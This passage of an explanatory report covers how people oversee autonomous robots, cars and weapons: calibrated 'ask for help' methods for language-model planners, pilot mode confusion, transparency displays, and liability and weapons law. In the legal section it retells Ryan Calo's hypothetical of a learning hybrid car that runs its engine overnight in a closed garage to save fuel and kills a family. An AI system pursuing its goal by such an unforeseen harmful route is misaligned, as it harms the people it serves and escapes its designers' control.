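Suppose there are nine past cases and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. The right answers scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest *κ* is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.52 and the metal one 0.36, both stay in the set and the robot asks which to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85 and nothing else reaches 0.30, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

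The method works because the new case is of the same kind as the others, so if all ten right answers were ranked by score, the new one would be equally likely to take any place. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate. If the model scores badly, the threshold falls, more options stay in the set, and the robot asks more often.

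If each step of a ten-step task had a separate 95% guarantee and the errors were independent, all ten steps would go right only 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, giving each past task the lowest score that any of its right answers received.

### How often it succeeded and how often it asked

In one test, KnowNo planned for a robot arm that sorted three toy foods by a person's preferences, though it had been told only some of them. In another, it planned for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A simpler method, Simple Set, added up the model's raw scores without KnowNo's calibration. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo, so that they could fairly compare how often each method asked for help.

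| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, and asking for help improved its results a great deal. But it asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, so it rarely worked autonomously. These rates are now mainly of historical interest because the language model, Google's PaLM 2, has long been superseded. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E whatever they contained, KnowNo still reached 87% success in the kitchen but asked for help in 86% of tasks.

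### What the coverage guarantee assumes

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. This guarantee covers the robot's choice of plan but not its ability to carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot failed to complete about one in eight of the tasks for which it had the right plan, which is why it finished only 76% overall.

New cases must also come from the same source as the past ones, so a robot that moves to a different kitchen may need new examples. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 labelled examples, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The language model must also receive a correct description, and the person must answer correctly when asked. KnowNo doesn't protect against a camera that mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one.

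A user could easily misread the percentage because it averages over all tasks, including those in which a person helped. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67 of every 100 tasks and acted alone in 33. About 13 of the 100 plans were wrong. If all 13 were among the 33 it handled alone, the robot would have been wrong in about 39% of the tasks that nobody checked, and the guarantee would still hold. A supervisor who wants to know how far to trust the robot when it doesn't ask for help needs a separate count of its errors in those tasks.

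*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes this as bounding the risk of failure without verifying individual actions. A shield does check each action. The two can be combined, since a shield could remove the metal bowl from the options before KnowNo scores them.

### Asking less, and asking for different things

Later, *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tried to reduce the number of questions by training a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to produce smaller prediction sets. Training repeatedly recalculates the threshold. If the right action scores above it, training penalises the model for any wrong action that also scores above it. If the right action scores below the threshold, training only pushes that action's score higher.

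They tested this in a simulated grid where a robot can take six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Before training, every action stayed in the set and the robot asked at every step. The table shows how often it asked after ordinary training and after training with the penalty.

| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM |
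|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Ordinary training accounted for most of the difference, and the penalty helped less as the target became stricter. At the 95% target, the robot with the penalty finished about half of its missions without asking anything. These are easy tasks with a short list of actions, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the kitchen.

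Wang and colleagues also ran 80 missions with objects the model hadn't trained on, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants, using the same threshold as before. The robot succeeded in 98.1% of them and asked for help at 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, and the missions were still of the same four kinds.

Other researchers have changed what the robot asks for. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot generates several possible movements, and a learned model predicts what each would lead to. A second model describes these outcomes in words, for example that the block ends up in the back right hole. A third chooses the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction then turns its scores into a set:

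- if the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out
- if it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant
- if it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to correct its movement and learns from the correction

The distinction matters to the supervisor because answering a question takes a few words, while making a correction may require guiding the arm by hand. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that didn't calibrate the model making the choice.

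*When to ASK* (2026) replaces the human helper with a small or medium-sized language model, which a trained agent consults when it is uncertain. This avoids waiting for a human, but a language model can give the wrong answer, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes correct help. Suppose the robot's set of possible actions contains the right one 95% of the time, the robot refers half its tasks to a helper, and the helper, whether a language model or a tired human, chooses wrongly in 10% of those. The guaranteed success rate then falls from 95% to 90%.

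### Pilots who did not know the mode

All four arrangements depend on the supervisor understanding what the system is doing or about to do. Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the same instruction can have different effects in each. Pilots know the modes but may be wrong about which one is active.

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied how pilots work with cockpit computers. In their 1997 review "Automation Surprises", they used the term **automation surprise** for cases where an aircraft does something its crew didn't expect, and the pilots ask what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. One cause is that the autopilot can change mode without a new instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Another is weak feedback, since the only sign of a change may be a few letters on a display.

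On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators couldn't establish the cause with certainty, but a leading explanation is that the crew entered "33" for a 3.3-degree descent while the autopilot was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

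Showing pilots the autopilot's mode doesn't ensure that they notice or understand it. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the autopilot's settings. They frequently missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes read the new mode without working out what the aircraft would do as a result.

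### Announcing the next action

A display could state the next action, so the supervisor doesn't have to work it out from the mode. Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested spoken announcements in *Why did my car just do that?* (2015). Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it braked, some heard what the car would do ("The car is braking"), some the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some both, and some nothing.

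Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Hearing only the reason led to better driving, and drivers preferred that message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The reason alone may have helped more than the action alone because a driver who hears only "the car is braking" still has to look for the reason, while one who hears "obstacle ahead" knows where to look.

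The stated reason also shows a supervisor how the system has interpreted its surroundings. Someone who hears "obstacle ahead" but sees an empty road knows the car has made a false detection. The Cruise taxi could in principle have announced "side impact, pulling over", and a person watching the front camera would have known this was wrong, though probably not before the car moved.

The car can also display its uncertainty. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow and showed one group a continuous display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive. That group took over faster on average when needed. They also trusted the car less, which was reasonable in snow, and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away was safe as long as the display was accurate. If the display wrongly showed that the car could handle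 the conditions, it would give no warning, and the driver might be looking at a phone.

Displays also take effort to use. In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed drivers in a simulator how uncertain the car was, using a stylised heartbeat with a number. The drivers took over more safely but had a significantly higher workload and did worse at a visual search task. For a supervisor watching several vehicles, the extra workload could cancel the benefit.

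An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people answered questions with advice from an AI system. They were more likely to accept the advice when the system explained it, whether the advice was right or wrong. The tasks involved reading and reasoning, so the effect may differ in a car, where the driver can look at the road. But a supervisor who approves an agent's actions by reading its explanations is in much the same position as the people in the study.

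### Movements that reveal the goal

A robot can also show what it intends by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of movement. A movement is **predictable** if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and **legible** if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement.

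Suppose two cups stand 4 decimetres in front of a robot's hand, one of them 1 decimetre to the left and the other 1 decimetre to the right. The predictable way to reach the right-hand cup is a straight line, but for the first part of the movement the hand could be heading for either. In Dragan and colleagues' model, the observer assumes that the robot prefers efficient movements. Both cups start equally far away, so the probability of each goal *G* given the movement so far is

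*P*(*G*) proportional to exp(−distance from the hand to *G*)

if the cost of a movement is its length in decimetres. Halfway along the straight line, the hand is 2.06 decimetres from the right-hand cup and 2.50 from the left-hand one. The observer therefore gives the right-hand cup a probability of 61%. If the hand instead swings out to a point 2 decimetres forward and 1.5 to the right, the distances are 2.06 and 3.20, and the probability is 76%. The whole movement is 11% longer. Dragan and colleagues have the robot search for movements that make the right goal likely as early as possible, and a legible movement can therefore be one that nobody would have predicted.

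For a later paper, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan and other colleagues had people work alongside a robot. Legible movements led to more fluent collaboration than predictable ones. Movements planned only to reach the goal without a collision could make coordination worse.

A car could similarly move to the left of its lane well before it steers left around an obstacle, so that its supervisor and other drivers can tell what it is about to do. It can't do this in an emergency, when the whole swerve takes less than a second. The method also works only if the observer has the right list of possible goals. If the robot is reaching for a knife behind the right-hand cup and the observer doesn't know the knife is there, the same movement will make them more confident that it is reaching for the cup.

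## Approval and legal responsibility when only the options are known

A person supervising an autonomous car may be held responsible for what it does even if they couldn't tell which action it would choose. Suppose the car might brake or swerve, and it swerves and injures a cyclist. Legal responsibility depends partly on what someone should have foreseen, which could mean the swerve itself, the range of things the car might do, or the injury.

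### Negligence and the paraffin lamp

Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's highest court ruled that they can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if they could not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp into the tent. It fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The Post Office was liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion.

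The same reasoning applies to a company that knows its car may brake, swerve or hold its course. Knowing these options makes many injuries foreseeable. If the company can foresee that a swerve might hit a cyclist, it can't avoid liability by showing that nobody could have predicted that particular swerve.

But foreseeable harm isn't always negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. This had been foreseeable, since balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, but the club wasn't liable because the chance of hitting anybody was so small. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

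*B* < *P* · *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a software change costs $50 per car each year and would prevent a swerve that causes $1 million of harm. If the yearly chance of that swerve is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 and the company should make the change. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 and the company may leave the software alone. The list of options is the same in both cases, so the list can establish what kind of harm to expect, but a court also needs some idea of the probabilities to decide whether the company was careless.

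### Where learned systems strain the test

The law professor Ryan Calo gives a hypothetical counterexample in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). A hybrid car that can experiment with ways to save fuel learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. Its designers had thought about crashes but never imagined that the car might poison anyone.

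*Hughes* may not help the family, because poisoning is arguably a different kind of harm from a collision. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different from a foreseeable splash and found the employer not liable. If the judges had described the harm as "burns", as in *Hughes*, the worker might have won.

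Calo's example is weaker when applied to a company that has listed its car's options properly. The list would include running the engine while parked in a closed garage, where exhaust fumes are a well-known danger. The designers' mistake was to consider the car's options only on the road.

Andrew Selbst's objection in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is harder to answer because it concerns the system's user. He argues that AI puts code users can't understand between their decisions and the consequences, and that users often can't predict the AI's errors or guard against them. A safety driver may know that the car sometimes swerves when it shouldn't, but if the swerve is over before the driver can react, it is hard to say what a more careful driver would have done. A negligence claim is then better aimed at whoever approved swerving in advance.

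### Why the Red Cross proposal is about effects

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", as Blanchard and colleagues quote it.

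The proposal concerns effects because the existing rules require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, Spoljaric (2024) asks how users can do that without knowing exactly what a weapon will strike.

An attacker can sometimes make the comparison without predicting each strike. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, gives the example of missile defences on warships, which fire without the crew approving each shot. He considers the risks relatively limited because the ships are on the high seas and incoming missiles are easy to identify. He is more concerned about weapons that search for targets. A combatant may surrender or be wounded after somebody activates the weapon, and it may not recognise that the person is now protected.

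The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable they are. Part of its objection is that such weapons reduce human beings to sensor data, an ethical problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve.

### Weighing unpredictability against harm

A ban on unpredictable weapons would have to distinguish them from predictable ones, but Blanchard and colleagues argue that there is no obvious line because predictability is a matter of degree. They add that predictability shouldn't be judged alone, since a highly unpredictable weapon with negligible impact might be acceptable under some conditions.

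They propose estimating each weapon's risk from four factors: the hazard it poses, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. A cluster munition is a greater hazard than one with a small blast, for example, and a time limit on the weapon's operation is a safeguard. The regulator then looks up the likelihood and severity of harm in a table. This is their preliminary version:

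| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The bands are much too wide for weapons, since a 0.1% chance of serious harm and a 19% chance both count as negligible. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such tables have critics and suggest that continuous scales could replace the bands. They also let the regulator treat a likelihood that appears to be below 20% but rests on weak data like a well-supported estimate of 20–40%, which raises the rating for major harm from low to high.

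The rating still doesn't settle whether to allow the weapon. For that, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* · *w*₁) / (*C* · *w*₂)

*I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as protecting civilians, *C* is how important the military purpose is in the case at hand, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the general weights of the two principles. A high *W* favours protecting the principle. Numbers are deliberately left out because there is no agreement on them and any choice could look arbitrary. The formula makes a disagreement explicit but can't resolve it, and it is unclear who should choose the weights for the whole world.

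Taddeo and colleagues make recommendations for national security more broadly. They argue that even a system without design errors can produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen when it went into use. Better debugging therefore wouldn't be enough. They recommend:

- governing the team of people and machines instead of the AI system alone
- setting standards for these teams, certifying how predictable the systems are and auditing the teams
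- including unpredictability in the cost-benefit analysis before deciding to use a system
- reducing the remaining risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP

ALARP comes from British safety law, which requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than Hand's formula. In the software example, a $50 change that removes $40 of expected harm isn't required under the formula but probably would be under ALARP. Taddeo and colleagues also want the acceptable risk to be lower for higher-impact decisions, and they warn that ALARP alone won't be sufficient.

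Testing can supply some of the evidence for such judgements. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a system reaches its answers. The system might be right for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they may need different thresholds for different uses.

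### What the UN weapons talks decided

Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, would prohibit using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

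The draft also says that states should make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. States can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. In effect, they would approve a set of permitted actions. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including through machine learning during the mission, so the approved set would stay the same.

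The December draft doesn't use the word "predictable", but a July 2026 draft would have required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Because the system's choice is which target to select, this wording comes closer to requiring that people can foresee the choice itself.

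The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but neither draft can be taken as the agreed text. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a meeting the following week that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's chair told the same meeting that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He didn't mention predictable functions in that summary.

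In another automatic United Nations transcript, from the evening of the adoption, the group's chair explained that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The test therefore covers every action available to the system, even if it is permitted to take only some of them. He also said that a weapon still meets the definition if people give it a class of targets and it decides which of them to attack.

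Türkiye then stated for the record that the passages phrased as obligations only reflect duties that states already have. These passages include paragraph 32, where the July draft prohibited weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. Türkiye added that human control needn't be constant or direct, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand.

The treaty's members met again in November for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer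 Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

No treaty yet specifically requires autonomous weapons to be predictable. The general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in the meantime.

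### Emergency manoeuvres on the road

Rules for cars are much more specific. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's input. Countries that apply it approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation sets a standard for results by requiring that the system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

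The regulation also limits what the car may do. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, steer around the danger, or do both. Under the original version, it must not cross the lane line while doing so. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so the running example's 2-metre swerve would be illegal even if the next lane were free.

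The original version also limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, which reduces the disadvantage of banning them from crossing the line. At that speed, the car in the running example needs 17.4 metres to stop and 14.9 metres to swerve, so the ban prevents it from avoiding the obstacle only when the gap is between those two distances. An amendment that came into force in 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour and automated lane changes.

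Another rule covers cars that cut in. If a slower car moves into the lane, the automated car must avoid hitting it as long as the time to collision at that moment is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other car must also keep its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The manufacturer doesn't have to show in advance how the car will avoid the collision.

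Test engineers check this by staging scenarios. They put an obstacle in the lane, have another car cut in, or have the car in front change lanes to reveal something stationary, and they choose the speeds and distances. The regulation's guidance compares the system with a model of a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to begin braking after judging that there is a risk. Passing these tests is good evidence about similar situations, but weaker evidence about a case like the Cruise collision, in which a pedestrian was thrown into the car's path.

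A broader regulation would cover automated driving beyond motorways. A UN working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. A new regulation under the relevant treaty enters into force at least six months after adoption, so on that timetable this one couldn't apply before 2027. The draft relies less on rules for particular manoeuvres and would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the car on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer would have to report problems once the car is in use.

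### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
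- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

None of this requires an overseer to predict the next output. But an overseer needs some expectation to notice unexpected performance, and a list of options provides only a weak one. Suppose the software can invite an applicant, reject them or refer them to a manager. An overseer who knows only this list would notice if the software emailed the applicant's current employer, but not if it rejected a qualified person, because rejection is on the list. They would have to know how the software should choose to catch that mistake.

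The EU has postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act exempts military systems. It also leaves cars mostly to vehicle regulation, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern the car in the running example.

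### Who answers for a bad choice

The four regimes require different things before and after an autonomous system acts.

| Regime | What people must foresee | What happens before use | Who answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | the kind of harm | no approval needed | whoever failed to take reasonable care |
| Law on weapons | the effects of an attack | the state reviews the weapon for its intended uses | the state, and sometimes individuals |
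| UN Regulation 157 | preventable collisions | authorities check limits on manoeuvres and test sample scenarios | depends on national law |
| EU AI Act | risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | the provider tests the system against thresholds set in advance | provider and user, each for their own duties |

Regulation 157 comes closest to approving a range of behaviour, because it sets limits and lets the car choose within them. Tests then check a sample of those choices. An assessment under the AI Act can also cover a range of future behaviour. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes that it specified in the original one.

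When actions are approved in advance and everyone has done their job, an injured person may be unable to prove that anyone was negligent. Suppose an autonomous car swerves and injures a cyclist. The manufacturer had reasonably included swerving in the permitted set, the authorities had tested it, and the safety driver had no time to react.

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, can fill this gap. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It makes a manufacturer liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer may have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the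 time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard to argue about a swerve its own engineers had listed as a possible action. In its recall, Cruise similarly treated its software's wrong choice between two designed responses as a defect.

There is no such insurer in war. According to the Lieber Institute article, commanders are entitled to assume that a weapon their state issues is lawful, if they stay within the state's limits on its use. Responsibility for approving a bad range of actions therefore falls mainly on the state. An individual is harder to convict because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning at least awareness that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew only that a weapon might strike a civilian bus probably doesn't meet that standard.

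The GGE on LAWS draft says that responsibility can't be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability. It doesn't say which individual should be held accountable if the designer, the reviewer and the commander all acted reasonably and the weapon chose badly.
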